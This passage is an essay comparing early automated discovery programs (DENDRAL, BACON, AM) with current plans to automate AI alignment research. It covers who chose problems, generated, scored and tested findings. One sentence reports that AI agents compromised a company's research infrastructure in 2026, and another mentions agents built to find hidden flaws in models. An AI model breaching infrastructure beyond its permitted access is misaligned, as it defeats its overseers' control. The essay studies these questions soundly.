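# What earlier automated discovery systems suggest about automating alignment research

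## Discovery programs and the plan to automate alignment research

An automated discovery system is a computer program that proposes scientific or mathematical findings and judges at least some of them itself. Researchers have built such systems since the 1960s in chemistry, mathematics, physics and biology. AI companies similarly want AI agents to do much of the research on whether AI systems are safe and how to make them safe. These agents are programs built on language models that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The older discovery systems provide the longest record of people automating parts of discovery.

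Most of these programs share a basic design, which Langley's *Integrated Systems for Computational Scientific Discovery* (2024) describes in general terms. The program starts with data to explain, some knowledge of the field and a search space, which is the set of all candidates it could produce from the building blocks and operations people gave it. It then searches this space for candidates that describe or explain the data. The space is usually far too big to search in full, so the program needs heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search without guaranteeing success.

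### How DENDRAL worked

DENDRAL, a family of programs that a Stanford group began writing in 1965, worked out the structure of molecules. A chemist often knows which atoms a molecule contains but not how they are joined, and the same atoms can usually join in many ways to form different molecules, called isomers. One source of evidence is the mass spectrometer, which bombards a sample with electrons and sorts the charged fragments by mass. The chemist then reasons backwards from the fragments to a structure that would have produced them.

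People chose the problem. According to *DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum wanted a scientific task for studying how hypotheses arise from data, and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg suggested this one. Lederberg was helping NASA plan its search for life on Mars and wanted a way to identify compounds that no library on Earth listed.

The full program went through three steps:

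1. It read the spectrum and applied rules of the form "these peaks imply that group of atoms". The results became constraints: groups that the molecule must contain and groups that it must not.
2. An algorithm that grew out of Lederberg's work listed every way of joining the atoms that respected the constraints and the number of bonds each atom can form. It listed each structure exactly once.
3. A second set of rules predicted how each candidate would break up in the spectrometer. The program compared the predicted spectrum with the real one and ranked the candidates by how well they matched.

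All three steps of DENDRAL represented a molecule as a graph, with points for atoms and lines for bonds. A system's representation is the language in which it writes its candidates, and it determines which candidates are short and easy to reach. Graphs suited DENDRAL's task well. They left out a molecule's three-dimensional shape, which the group had to add later, but a mass spectrometer reveals little about shape.

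A session with CONGEN, the project's interactive structure generator, illustrates the second step. The user typed in a formula of twelve carbon atoms, fourteen hydrogens and one oxygen, then added nine constraints, for instance that the oxygen was on a five-membered ring and that there were no methyl groups. CONGEN first treated the known pieces as solid blocks and found 18 ways to put them together. It then opened up the ring, which gave 29 arrangements, and after that the remaining blocks, which gave 47 complete structures. A chemist who wanted fewer had to find another constraint.

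Nearly everything the program used to narrow its lists came from chemists. Carl Djerassi, a leading authority on mass spectrometry, saw an early demonstration and was unimpressed by the chemistry, but he lent the project experts from his laboratory. One of them, Alan Duffield, met with the programmer Bruce Buchanan almost daily to turn Duffield's knowledge into rules. Much of that knowledge had never been fully written down. The group's first theory of fragmentation was that every bond breaks, one at a time. This was nearly right for amino acids but failed for other families of compounds, so the group added more rules. Lindsay and colleagues count roughly 50 for interpreting spectra, and estimate that encoding all the chemical knowledge took thousands of hours.

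### What it found, and how much that mattered

The program's own strength was that it could list every possible structure. The formula of benzene, six carbons and six hydrogens, allows 217 structures in theory, and adding one oxygen atom raises the number to 2,237. People make mistakes when compiling lists like these. In *Applications of Artificial Intelligence for Chemical Inference*, Masinter, Sridharan and colleagues (1973) checked their generator against isomer lists published by the chemist Alexandru Balaban. The program's results matched his lists of hydrocarbons. For another formula, Balaban had 59 isomers and the program produced 62. Balaban's method should have yielded the three extra structures, and the group attributed their omission to its manual steps.

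They also asked three chemists to write out by hand all the isomers of a molecule with six carbons and eight hydrogens. There are 159. One chemist left out four, another seven and the third one, and all three listed some structures twice. None of them drew a legal structure that the program had missed. As a check, the group also wrote a separate program that only counted isomers. Its totals matched the generator's, though it was too slow to go beyond five atoms other than hydrogen.

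DENDRAL did correct the published record, but it is less clear how much the correction was worth. Gray (1987), in *Dendral and Meta-Dendral*, objected that the comparison with chemists was unrealistic, because working chemists rarely assemble a molecule from a pile of identical atoms. They have a few large fragments and know where the sample came from. Gray, who had co-written several of the project's papers, could trace only about eight published applications of CONGEN. He also noted that working out a structure was the one enjoyable part of a natural-products chemist's job and the last part anyone would give away. Buchanan and Lederberg (1988) replied in *On Gray's Interpretation of the Dendral Project and Programs*, but the project's own retrospective five years later largely supports Gray on how little the programs were used, and describes their effect on organic chemistry as quite limited.

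The retrospective's explanation is that the program helped most when it left between a dozen and a hundred candidates. With only a few, the chemist could probably have managed alone, and a list of a thousand left the problem unsolved. An informal check of about a dozen published papers supports the same conclusion. DENDRAL often found other structures that fitted the constraints the chemists had reported. In all but one case, further experiments showed that the chemist had picked the right structure, presumably by using knowledge missing from the paper.

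A second program, Meta-DENDRAL, was meant to automate the chemists' part of the work. From the spectra of molecules of known structure, it proposed new fragmentation rules. Buchanan and Feigenbaum reported in 1978 that it had found rules for three families of compounds for which nobody had published any. But Gray held that the project's theory-forming programs never derived new knowledge, and that the rules were too narrow and too poor at distinguishing structures to be useful.

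### Five working parts

DENDRAL's builders called their third step "testing". "Scoring" is a better name, because the program only compared its candidates with existing data, using rules that might be wrong. Gray notes that a high rank did not prove a structure. Proof required X-ray crystallography or a suitable form of nuclear magnetic resonance, both done outside the program. If scoring and testing are counted separately, a discovery system has five parts.

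| Working part | What it involves | Who or what did it in DENDRAL |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | Deciding what to explain, and from which data | Lederberg and Feigenbaum, then the chemist with an unknown compound |
| Generating | Producing candidates | The program |
| Scoring | Ranking candidates by a measure inside the system | The program, with the chemists' rules |
| Judging novelty | Telling a new finding from a rediscovery, one that people already knew | People, who compared the output with printed lists |
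| Testing | Validation: checking a finding by a test that does not depend on the system that proposed it | Chemists in the laboratory |

The program did two of the five tasks, and for one of those it relied on knowledge from outside. Other early systems divided the work differently. *Automated Scientific Discovery* (Kramer, Cerrato and colleagues, 2023) calls BACON the first system to discover equations from data, but BACON depended on its users for measurements. AM proposed mathematical concepts. Its author, Lenat, judged in *EURISKO* that it became less productive because it could not find new heuristics for the fields it opened up. Langley, who wrote BACON, complains that after four decades the field has worked almost entirely on single components and hardly at all on joining them, which the AI companies plan to do.

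### What the companies want to automate

Alignment research is work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on finding out whether they do. If a chatbot agrees with people too readily, a researcher might write several hundred questions in which the user states a false belief, count how often the model agrees, change the training and count again. Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a neural network and how it produces the network's behaviour. An interpretability researcher could study the same fault by looking for a pattern of internal activity that appears when a statement is false, suppressing that pattern, and checking whether the answers change. A machine can do the counting in both cases, but it is less clear that a machine, or anyone, can tell from the count how the model will behave with real users.

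Jan Leike, who then led alignment work at OpenAI, proposed automating alignment research in a 2022 essay, *A minimal viable product for alignment*. Leike argued that people needed only one AI system good enough at alignment research, and trustworthy enough, to help align its successors, rather than a solution to alignment for every future system. The proposal relies on the claim that checking research is easier than producing it, so human researchers can supervise far more work than they could do themselves. One objection is that the plan needs an aligned AI before it can start. OpenAI answered in a statement of its approach that August that the first such system would need human-level ability only in the relevant fields, and should therefore be easier to align than a much more capable one.

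In July 2023 OpenAI made this a programme, called Superalignment, led by Leike and the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. It aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher that the company could then run in large numbers. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then and set a four-year deadline. Ten months later both leaders resigned and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike joined Anthropic and announced a new group there that would work on three subjects, one of them automated alignment research. In 2025 Anthropic's researchers built agents that search other models for hidden flaws, and by 2026 agents were working on alignment problems whose solutions could be scored numerically.

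On a livestream in autumn 2025, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, predicted AI at the level of a research intern by September 2026 and systems capable of more advanced research by March 2028, as The Information reported. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) announced that the company had reached the intern-level goal. It defines the intern as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday.

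The same document shows roughly how the five parts stood that summer. People still set the research priorities and decided which ideas and results to pursue. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning. More than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed someone to step in at least once. The agents were much more capable assistants than DENDRAL, but the division of labour was similar. The 2028 target would change that division. Fortune (2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions, a job DENDRAL's builders never tried to hand over.

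The companies argue that if AI speeds up the work that makes models more capable, safety research done at human speed will fall behind, so safety research has to use AI to speed up too. OpenAI says it is building the automated researcher partly because such a system could help solve alignment. It adds that it cannot assume alignment and safety will keep pace, and that it does not yet know how to get safely to AI that fully improves itself. Because the company intends the same system to advance both capabilities and alignment, the plan helps safety catch up only if agents are at least as useful for alignment as they are for everything else. Unlike DENDRAL, the agents are also part of the problem under study. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down part of its training system while it added restrictions.

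### Old machines or the nature of the work

How relevant the earlier record is to this plan depends on which of the old limits came from the technology of the time and which are inherent in discovery.

Some of the limits on earlier discovery systems came from the technology of their time and no longer apply. The first large version of DENDRAL ran on a computer in Santa Monica over a long-distance telephone line, which cost about $2,000 a month in phone bills. The thousands of hours spent encoding chemistry by hand seem to be a limit of the same kind, since a current language model learns a great deal of chemistry from its training text.

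In 1993, Lindsay and colleagues identified three drawbacks to having a program generate its hypotheses as English sentences. There are far too many possible sentences, and no fixed length is sure to be long enough for the answer. The obvious ways of generating sentences also ignored meaning, while the evidence that should narrow them down is all about meaning. Language models have removed the third drawback and, in practice, much of the first. But a researcher with a hundred ideas from a language model cannot say what is missing from the list, whereas a chemist using DENDRAL could say exactly which structures the program had ruled out and why.

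Testing is the other hard part. A better generator would have given DENDRAL's users better candidates, but they would still have needed X-ray crystallography to test them. Nobody yet has an equivalent test for some questions in alignment research.

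## Choosing the data and the variables: BACON

BACON is a series of programs that look for laws in tables of numbers. As with DENDRAL, people chose the problems and supplied the data. BACON's rules are simple enough to work through by hand, so it is easier to see how much of each discovery came from the program and how much from the way people set up the table.

Langley (1977) presented the first version of BACON and developed later ones with Herbert Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow. The name refers to Francis Bacon and to the idea that a scientist can start from data, without a theory, and look for a compact law that describes it.

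### Three rules and Kepler's third law

BACON relates two numerical quantities by means of three rules, which Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, state roughly like this:

- If two quantities rise together, define their ratio and examine its values.
- If one quantity rises as the other falls, define their product and examine its values.
- If a quantity is nearly constant, propose that it always has that value.

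BACON treats a ratio or product it has defined like a measured quantity, so it can form products of ratios, ratios of products and so on.

Under Kepler's third law, D³/P² has the same value for every planet, where D is the planet's average distance from the Sun and P is its period, the time it takes to go round once. BACON.1, an early version of the program, received data on three invented planets with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27.

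| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 9 | 27 | 0.333 | 3 | 1 |

1. D and P rise together, so the program divides one by the other. D/P comes out as 1, 0.5 and 0.333, which is not constant.
2. D rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies them. D²/P comes out as 1, 2 and 3.
3. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the program multiplies those two. D³/P² comes out as 1 every time, and the program proposes that it always will.

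Miller and Banerjee (2025), in *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data*, rebuilt the program in a modern programming language, and their version takes an extra step through D²/P² before reaching the same result. Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981), in *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, gave a later version, BACON.4, data on six real planets, with distances relative to the Earth's and periods in days. BACON.4 went through the same three steps and found a constant of 7.50 millionths for all six.

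The search took only three steps, mainly because the program started with a table of two variables that both mattered, so it had one pair to compare. A table with twenty columns has 190 pairs, and most of them would lead the program to compute meaningless ratios.

The numbers also had no errors, because BACON's developers had made up the three planets to fit the law exactly. They acknowledged this in a 1987 book, as Heeffer's *Models of Scientific Discovery* points out.

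Finally, BACON needed only multiplication and division to reach Kepler's law. Miller and Banerjee cap the number of steps their version may take, and the lowest cap that allows it to find Kepler's law allows only ten possible relations. BACON could not have found a law that needed the sine of an angle, because it had no rule for computing sines. The programmers had also decided in advance that an answer would be a quantity that stays constant.

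### Discovery as search

Simon and his co-authors wanted to do more than recover old laws. They argued that scientific discovery is ordinary problem solving applied to unusual problems, and so doesn't need a theory of its own. A large scientific problem breaks up into smaller ones, and they saw no reason to think the smaller ones require a special kind of thought.

Their argument depends on a distinction between strong and weak methods. A strong method is one that experts have tailored to a field they understand well. A weak method, such as trying a candidate, seeing how far off it is and changing it, needs little knowledge and works almost anywhere. Nobody has strong methods yet at the edge of a science, so Simon and colleagues drew the ironic conclusion that even great scientists doing revolutionary work have to search for solutions much as novices do.

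BACON.4 was their evidence that weak methods can be enough. Besides using the rules above, it could look for a common divisor in a set of numbers and build up laws with several variables by changing one at a time. For example, it found that pressure times volume is constant for a fixed amount of gas at a fixed temperature. It then varied the temperature, treated that constant as new data, and found how the constant was related to temperature. Varying the amount of gas in the same way gave it the full ideal gas law. These methods were not specific to gases, and the same program recovered Ohm's law, Archimedes' law and several laws of nineteenth-century chemistry.

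BACON could also define a quantity that was not in its table. Suppose a spring joins two blocks, and someone stretches it, lets go and measures each block's acceleration. For any pair of blocks, the ratio of the two accelerations is always the same. BACON.4 worked with five blocks, A to E. With A as the first block, the ratios were 1.20 for B, 0.80 for C, 1.60 for D and 1.80 for E. The program could not put a block's name into a formula, so it defined a new property of the second block and set its values equal to these ratios.

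So far this is circular. But when B became the first block, the ratios were 0.667 for C, 1.33 for D and 1.50 for E, and dividing each by the number already stored for that block gives 0.833 every time, which the definition did not guarantee. The new property is mass. Simon and colleagues helped a little by telling the program that the same blocks could be either first or second in a pair.

This seems to be the best evidence for their view, because the program went beyond combining the columns it had. They acknowledged that BACON.4 had found nothing new to science, and that it neither designed experiments nor invented instruments. They also conceded that until such a program made a substantial new discovery, critics could say that the programmers had unintentionally built in the necessary knowledge. They knew of no formal procedure for deciding whether that had happened, but they had looked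 for signs of it in the program and found few.

### Hand-picked data

BACON's best-known critics looked for the hidden help in the data. In *High-level perception, representation, and analogy*, Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) objected to AI programs, including BACON, that start from representations written by hand. In the main passage, which Harkness reproduces in *Salient Sentence Summary*, they argued that Kepler had so many kinds of data, open to so many interpretations, that giving BACON two neat columns of data was a case of "20-20 hindsight". They wrote that BACON works only in "a world of hand-picked, pre-structured data", and so never meets the difficulties that Kepler, Galileo and Ohm had to overcome.

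Chalmers and colleagues' account of perception weighs against having another program prepare the table for BACON. They consider a similar proposal for programs that draw analogies, in which a separate module would turn raw situations into tidy representations. People see the same situation differently depending on the context and their own state of mind, so a module that always gave the same representation would miss what makes perception useful. In Kepler's case, a table of distances and periods is the right one only for someone who already suspects that the two are related.

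### What Kepler and Ptolemy had to work with

The BACON group said that their programs help to explain how the historical discoveries came about, and that for Kepler's third law and the law of refraction, they gave the program essentially the data available at the time. Heeffer, a historian of science at Ghent University, checked both claims.

The law of refraction describes how light bends when it passes from one material into another, such as from air into water. For a given pair of materials, the sine of the angle at which the light arrives divided by the sine of the angle at which it continues is the same for every angle. BACON.4's table had nine rows, three angles for each of three pairs of materials, and it listed the sines instead of the angles. Its developers explained that they had told the program to look at sines because it had no rules for trigonometry. A later version received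 the lengths of two sides of a triangle, but their ratio is the sine, so this gave the program just as much help.

Heeffer also found that the rows could not have come from any experiment in the first half of the seventeenth century, because they describe light passing from a vacuum into water or oil, and nobody could experiment with a vacuum then. The light also bends the wrong way, which inverts the law. In the table as Heeffer prints it, three of the supposed sines are greater than 1, which is impossible.

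For centuries the main authority on refraction was a set of tables that Ptolemy compiled in the second century. For light going from air into water, an angle of 10 degrees becomes 8, 20 becomes 15.5, 30 becomes 22.5, and so on up to 80, which becomes 50. Each increase in the refracted angle is exactly half a degree smaller than the one before. Heeffer fitted a curve to these figures and found that they perfectly match the quadratic formula r = 0.825i − 0.0025i², where i is the incoming angle and r is the refracted angle, both in degrees. The sine law, which is the correct one, fits less well and gives a little under 48 degrees for an incoming angle of 80. A program that looked for the best fit to the historical data would therefore have found the wrong law. One early version of BACON included a curve-fitting routine, and Heeffer thinks it should have found the quadratic formula from Ptolemy's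 data.

The numbers are regular because somebody had adjusted them. Astronomers had long built tables whose values changed by steadily shrinking steps, and Heeffer thinks the refraction tables follow the same custom. Kepler, who used a similar table by the medieval scholar Witelo, noticed the pattern and concluded that Witelo had adjusted his measurements. So the "raw" data of the time already contained a theory, and Kepler made progress partly by distrusting the data.

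Heeffer's results on Kepler's third law are more mixed. The distances in a later run, with BACON.3, agree well with the figures that Kepler had. But that version received angles instead of periods and used them to calculate a slope for each planet, and Kepler's book has no such table. Kepler also had the necessary data for seventeen years before he found the law in 1618. During that time he was trying to match the planets to proportions from geometry and music. Heeffer acknowledges that Kepler left no account of how the law occurred to him, so Heeffer's conclusion that induction from data does not fit this discovery at all goes too far.

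Heeffer also objects that the three invented planets fit another formula, P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 6/10, which likewise gives periods of 1, 8 and 27 for distances of 1, 4 and 9. He considers this formula simpler and asks why BACON did not find it. His answer is that BACON's designers had set up the rules to find Kepler's law. The point about simplicity is weak, because a quadratic has three adjustable numbers and can pass through any three points with different distances, whereas Kepler's law has only one. But the example does show that three planets were not enough to distinguish the two formulas. A fourth planet at distance 16 would have been enough, because Kepler's law gives it a period of 64 and the quadratic gives 69. With three points, BACON arrived at Kepler's law because its rules could express that law but not the quadratic. The run on six real planets is much less open to this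 criticism.

Heeffer's own account of refraction also involves a search. Kepler drew a diagram of light rays entering water and guessed that some pair of lines in it would have the same ratio at every angle. Heeffer lists eleven ratios that Kepler tried and rejected. Two others in the same diagram would have given him the law of refraction, and Heeffer believes Descartes probably found it there. Once Kepler had drawn the diagram, there was little left to search. A program that works from his guess can generate all his ratios, and only nine simple ones remain if both lines must start from the same point. Heeffer therefore keeps Simon's idea of search but applies it to lines in a diagram instead of columns of numbers.

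### Noise, useless variables and later versions

Some of the jobs that people did for BACON turned out to be fairly easy to automate. Langley (1979), in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3*, already reported that the program could discover irrelevant variables and ignore them. If changing a quantity made no difference to the result, the program recorded that and moved on. FAHRENHEIT, Zytkow's successor to BACON, marked such variables so that it would not spend time on them in later experiments.

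The order in which BACON varied its variables was another hidden form of help. Black's law gives the final temperature of a mixture of two liquids from their masses and initial temperatures. In the runs that the group reported, BACON always varied the temperatures first. Langley and Zytkow show that it would have failed if it had started with a mass. When one unit of water at 20 degrees is mixed with a mass M of water at 40 degrees, the final temperature is 20(1 + 2M)/(1 + M), and BACON's rules could not find that formula. FAHRENHEIT moved a troublesome variable to the end of the queue, which solved this case but did not guarantee success in others.

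FAHRENHEIT also chose some of its own measurements, in a simulated laboratory. With 0.1 kg of water at 30 degrees and 5 kg of mercury, Black's law holds only if the mercury starts between −18 and 142 degrees, because outside that range the water would freeze or boil. To find the upper limit, the program raised the mercury's temperature in steps that doubled each time until the law failed, then kept halving the gap between the last success and the first failure. BACON would have measured at the values people suggested and treated the law as holding everywhere.

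Errors in the data were harder to deal with, and BACON.4 tolerated only small ones. Miller and Banerjee made their version, BACON.7, more robust by averaging over many small comparisons. They tested it against PySR, a modern program that searches for formulas, on small data sets with added random error. On the ideal gas law, BACON.7's formula predicted the true values with about a tenth of PySR's mean squared error. On Ohm's law, with 27 data points, PySR found the right form only when the data had no error. PySR did better on larger and noisier sets.

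When BACON.7 finds no relationship, it loosens its tolerance and tries again, so that "a relationship will inevitably be found", as Miller and Banerjee put it. They also count a test as a success if any one combination of settings produces the correct form of the law. That is reasonable for a known law such as Ohm's, but with an unknown law, someone would still have to decide whether the program had found a real relation or had merely loosened its tolerance until something fitted.

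None of these versions generated its own list of variables. FAHRENHEIT could set aside a useless variable, but it could not detect that one was missing.

Valdes-Perez (1996), in *Computer science research on scientific discovery*, thought that critics made too much of programs being given their variables. All science relies on problems that earlier scientists solved, so he saw no reason why a program should have to decide for itself which variables might be relevant. He also thought that not being fully autonomous was no more a devastating criticism of a program than having co-workers is of a paper's co-author. How scientists originally did a task doesn't matter to someone who wants to automate it.

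The last argument answers much of Heeffer's historical case, at least for people who want useful programs rather than a theory of Kepler's mind. Langley and Zytkow had already accepted that the programs' steps differed in detail from those of the early scientists, and claimed only that the programs could discover the same laws. Valdes-Perez is also right that Kepler inherited his variables from other astronomers. These points defend BACON as a tool, but people who plan to hand research over to machines also need to know how much of the work a program does, and BACON's developers chose the variables themselves.

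### Easy problems and hard ones

Battleday and Gershman (2024), in *Artificial intelligence for science*, restate the hindsight objection for modern AI. In the "easy problem", people specify the inputs, the outputs and how to measure the error, and a program looks for the best solution. Predicting a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence is an easy problem in this sense, although solving it took a great deal of engineering. The "hard problem" is to come up with such a problem, which includes deciding which phenomena a theory should explain and what constraints it has to meet. They stress that every graduate student looking for a topic faces the hard problem, not only people like Einstein.

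One of their examples is STAHLp, a program by Rose and Langley that rediscovered the role of oxygen. It began with two beliefs from eighteenth-century chemistry. One was that mercury consists of calx of mercury (now called mercury oxide) and phlogiston, a substance that supposedly escaped when things burned. The other was that calx of mercury consists of mercury and a colourless gas. Substituting the first belief into the second gives calx = calx + phlogiston + gas. Cancelling the calx leaves nothing on one side and phlogiston and gas on the other. The program treated this as a contradiction, compared several repairs, and chose the one that disturbed the fewest other beliefs. It added the gas to the mercury side of the first belief.

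The reasoning is neat, but the input had already removed most of the difficulty. According to Battleday and Gershman, chemists on the European continent did not think air could combine chemically with anything, so they would not have put a gas on such a list. Many also believed that substances could dissipate into nothing, and if they can, an equation with an empty side is not a contradiction. Lavoisier first had to persuade himself that gases belonged in chemistry and that the weights on both sides should balance. Rose and Langley had also picked their two statements from a large and inconsistent body of observations. Battleday and Gershman suggest that including others, such as the coloured fumes that rise when nitrous acid meets mercury, might have changed the program's conclusion.

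The same division of labour can occur in alignment research. With the chatbot that agrees too readily, reducing the number of false statements it accepts is easy, but deciding what to count is hard.

Battleday and Gershman held that the hard problem was beyond the algorithms of 2024, but agents have since begun to choose parts of their own workflow. The boundary of what programs could do had also moved earlier, when FAHRENHEIT automated the search for where a law stops holding, which BACON had left to people. Battleday and Gershman add that scientists keep going back and forth between the two problems. They try to solve a problem, learn from the failure that they had posed it badly, and pose another. Lavoisier's equations would not balance until he allowed for several kinds of air with different densities, which led him to build new equipment. A program with a fixed table and a fixed goal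 cannot revise the problem in this way, however well it searches.

### The case for human intervention

Langley drew a practical lesson from BACON's critics. *The Computer-Aided Discovery of Scientific Knowledge* (Langley, 1998) identifies five steps at which the developers or users of a discovery system can influence what it does. Langley recommends such influence as the best way to use the software, though earlier writers had treated it as a kind of cheating, and he wants future systems to make it easier for people to step in. As evidence, he presents seven new discoveries from the scientific literature that people made with the help of programs, and describes what the people contributed to each.

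The applications he cites come from many fields. A program called AutoClass sorted spectra from an infrared satellite. Others looked for rules to predict which chemicals cause mutations, or cancer in rodents. Other work dealt with the growth of phytoplankton and the properties of metallurgical slags. Graffiti, a program by the mathematician Siemion Fajtlowicz, proposed conjectures about graphs, and a journal of graph theory later published a proof of one of them. In chemistry, researchers tested 41 computer-generated hypotheses about how a single catalytic reaction proceeds. These applications were progress over BACON's rediscoveries, and they answer the complaint that such programs could only find what their authors already knew.

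Langley's seven cases are weaker evidence for the recommendation itself. They are all successes, so they cannot show how often people and programs worked together and found nothing. They also do not show that the programs would have done worse with less help.

Langley's later paper with Will Bridewell, *Two Kinds of Knowledge in Scientific Discovery* (2010), bears more directly on that second question. It describes a system that builds models of the mechanisms behind a set of data. Some of its models made no scientific sense, and some of these fit the data better than plausible models did. Bridewell and Langley then gave the system constraints on what a sensible model looks like, a kind of knowledge that scientists often leave unstated. This help did more than save time, because the system had been ranking some of the wrong models higher.

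In *Some Recent Human-Computer Discoveries in Science and What Accounts for Them*, Valdes-Perez (1995) tries to work out which kind of human help mattered most. He looks at published discoveries in biology, chemistry and physics that he and his collaborators had made with programs, and asks what they had in common. He concludes that each one used a new representation of the task, so that the program searched a space nobody had searched for that task before. He contrasts this with the older explanation, from work like DENDRAL, that a program's success came from the amount of expert knowledge in it. Epstein, in *Knowledge Representation in Automated Scientific Discovery*, goes further and writes that with the right representation "discovery becomes nearly effortless".

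That is probably too strong as a general rule. Valdes-Perez was explaining his own successes, and a new representation that led nowhere would not have appeared on his list. But his conclusion fits the other cases. BACON found the sine law with hardly any work once its table listed sines, and STAHLp needed only a few steps once gases counted as chemical substances.

Valdes-Perez adds that the representation need not be new to science as a whole, because people can assemble it from pieces already used elsewhere in natural science or computer science. He thought this gave computer scientists a larger role in the natural sciences. It also suggests that this step depends less on sudden insight than on wide reading, which language models have and BACON did not.

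## Generating new concepts: AM and its programming language

Douglas Lenat wrote AM for his doctorate at Stanford in the mid-1970s. He designed the program to invent mathematical concepts, look for examples of them, identify relationships among them and build further concepts from them. Unlike BACON, it had no table of data to work from and no fixed form for its answers. In about an hour of computing time, it went from sets to prime numbers. After that it produced less and less of value, and Lenat spent much of the next six years working out why.

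### Concepts, heuristics and an agenda

AM began with 115 concepts, most of them from elementary set theory, such as union, equality and the deletion of an element. They did not include numbers or proof. In *AM*, Lenat (1976) explains that he was aiming for the concepts a child of about four has. Each concept was a record with about 25 slots, including ones for its definition, examples, generalisations and worth (on a scale from 0 to 1000). Most slots were blank at the start. AM only picked slots and tried to fill them, but this often created a new concept with blank slots of its own.

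Lenat's thesis lists 242 heuristics, which he drew from his own mathematical training and from books by writers such as George Pólya. According to one, if ten times as many things fail a test as pass it, a looser version of the test may be more interesting. According to another, if a function maps one set into an ordered set, the inputs that give extreme values are worth examining. Applied to the function that lists a number's divisors, with the lists ordered by length, this rule leads to the primes.

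The program ran in a loop:

1. It took the task with the highest priority from a list called the agenda. A typical task was "fill in examples of sets".
2. It gathered the heuristics attached to the concept in question and to the more general concepts above it.
3. It ran them until they finished or the task used up its allowance, usually about 30 seconds of processor time.
4. The heuristics filled slots, created concepts or added new tasks to the agenda. Each task came with reasons, and each reason had a number. AM combined the numbers into a priority, so a task that several heuristics had proposed for different reasons moved up the list.

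DENDRAL's rules cut down a complete list of structures, so removing a rule made the search larger. AM had no such list and used its heuristics to generate its next steps. Its search shrank when a heuristic was removed, and with no heuristics it would have done nothing.

### From sets to Goldbach's conjecture

Lenat's appendix, *Traces of AM in Action* (1976), describes in detail how AM arrived at the concept of number, starting from equality. AM had about 100 examples of sets, lists and similar structures, and it tested random pairs for equality. Only about 1 per cent were equal, so AM used a heuristic to propose a looser version of the test.

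In AM, two lists were equal if their first elements were equal and the rest of each list was equal too. One heuristic suggested dropping one of these two conditions. Without the condition on first elements, the test moved down both lists one element at a time and succeeded if they ended together, which meant they had the same length. About 10 per cent of pairs passed, and the user renamed the test "Same-length". Dropping the other condition gave a test that compared only first elements, and AM did little with it.

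Next, a rule called CANONIZE searched for a function f that would convert structures to a standard form, so that two structures x and y have the same length exactly when f(x) and f(y) are equal. AM found by experiment that changing the order of the elements didn't affect Same-length, the test for equal length, but that repeated elements did count. The standard form therefore had to be a bag, a collection that ignores order but can contain the same thing more than once. Since the test didn't depend on what the elements were, AM replaced every element with the symbol T, so any structure with three elements became (T T T). Lenat named these bags "Numbers".

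Arithmetic then came from operations on bags that AM already had:

| Operation on bags | Example | What it becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Union | (T T T) and (T T) give (T T T T T) | Addition |
| Intersection | (T T T) and (T T T T) give (T T T) | The smaller of two numbers |
| Difference | (T T T T) less (T T T) gives (T) | Subtraction |
| Deleting an element | (T T T) becomes (T T) | Subtracting 1 |

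In his later paper on EURISKO, AM's successor, Lenat attaches little significance to AM's discovery of arithmetic, because AM had started with the concept of a bag, which is the natural way to represent what arithmetic works on. BACON got similar help when its users listed sines instead of angles.

AM reached multiplication in four ways, including repeated addition. It then inverted multiplication to get all the ways of writing a number as a product, which gave it each number's divisors. It sorted numbers by how many divisors they had. Only 1 had one divisor, the primes had two, and the numbers with three were all perfect squares. AM conjectured that a number has two divisors exactly when its square has three. It also found that every number it tried could be written as a product of primes in only one way.

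By analogy, AM looked at the ways of writing a number as a sum. It found that for even numbers, at least one of these sums always consisted of primes. The user named this Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. It was task 198 in the best run.

### How much of it was good

*Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics*, a conference paper that Lenat published the following year, says that AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in one hour. In the more modest account in the thesis, Lenat judged some 130 of about 200 new concepts acceptable, meaning that a mathematician might have considered them, and the other sixty or seventy "real losers". About two dozen of the acceptable concepts were significant.

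One of AM's poor concepts was an operation that checks whether two things are equal and then inserts the answer, True or False, into a third thing. AM also repeatedly composed Compose, its operation for applying one function after another, with itself, producing an operation that takes five other operations as inputs. Lenat counted two moments of insight and about twenty times as many moments of "stupid misdirection".

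Almost everything good that AM found was a rediscovery. Two ideas were new to Lenat. One was the concept of numbers with unusually many divisors, which he later learned the mathematician Ramanujan had defined in 1915. The other was a small application of Goldbach's conjecture to angles.

Lenat also altered AM to see which parts mattered. When he started every concept with the same worth, AM made nearly the same major discoveries but took about three times as long. Picking a random task from the top twenty, instead of the best one, also slowed it by about a factor of three. The heuristics still helped, because AM slowed by a factor of at least a hundred when he removed nearly all guidance about what to do next. But a small change to the starting concepts could do more damage than a fairly large change to the ranking, as when Lenat deleted equality and AM never reached numbers.

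In a more encouraging experiment, Lenat gave AM geometric concepts such as point, line and triangle, but no new heuristics, and it came up with parallel lines and with similar and congruent triangles. The heuristics were evidently not just a coded description of arithmetic. But Lenat reckoned that AM advanced only one level in geometry and two in its original field, first from sets to numbers and then from numbers to primes and factorisation.

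### Short programs that happened to be mathematics

At first Lenat blamed the decline on the heuristics. *Evaluating AM* (1978), a revised chapter of the thesis, explains that AM had fewer and fewer specific rules for the concepts it was creating. When it dealt with numbers, for example, it had to fall back on rules about objects in general. Lenat thought the remedy was to have the program discover new heuristics the same way it discovered mathematical concepts. This was much harder than he expected, and the failure led to a different explanation, which Lenat and Brown presented in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1983).

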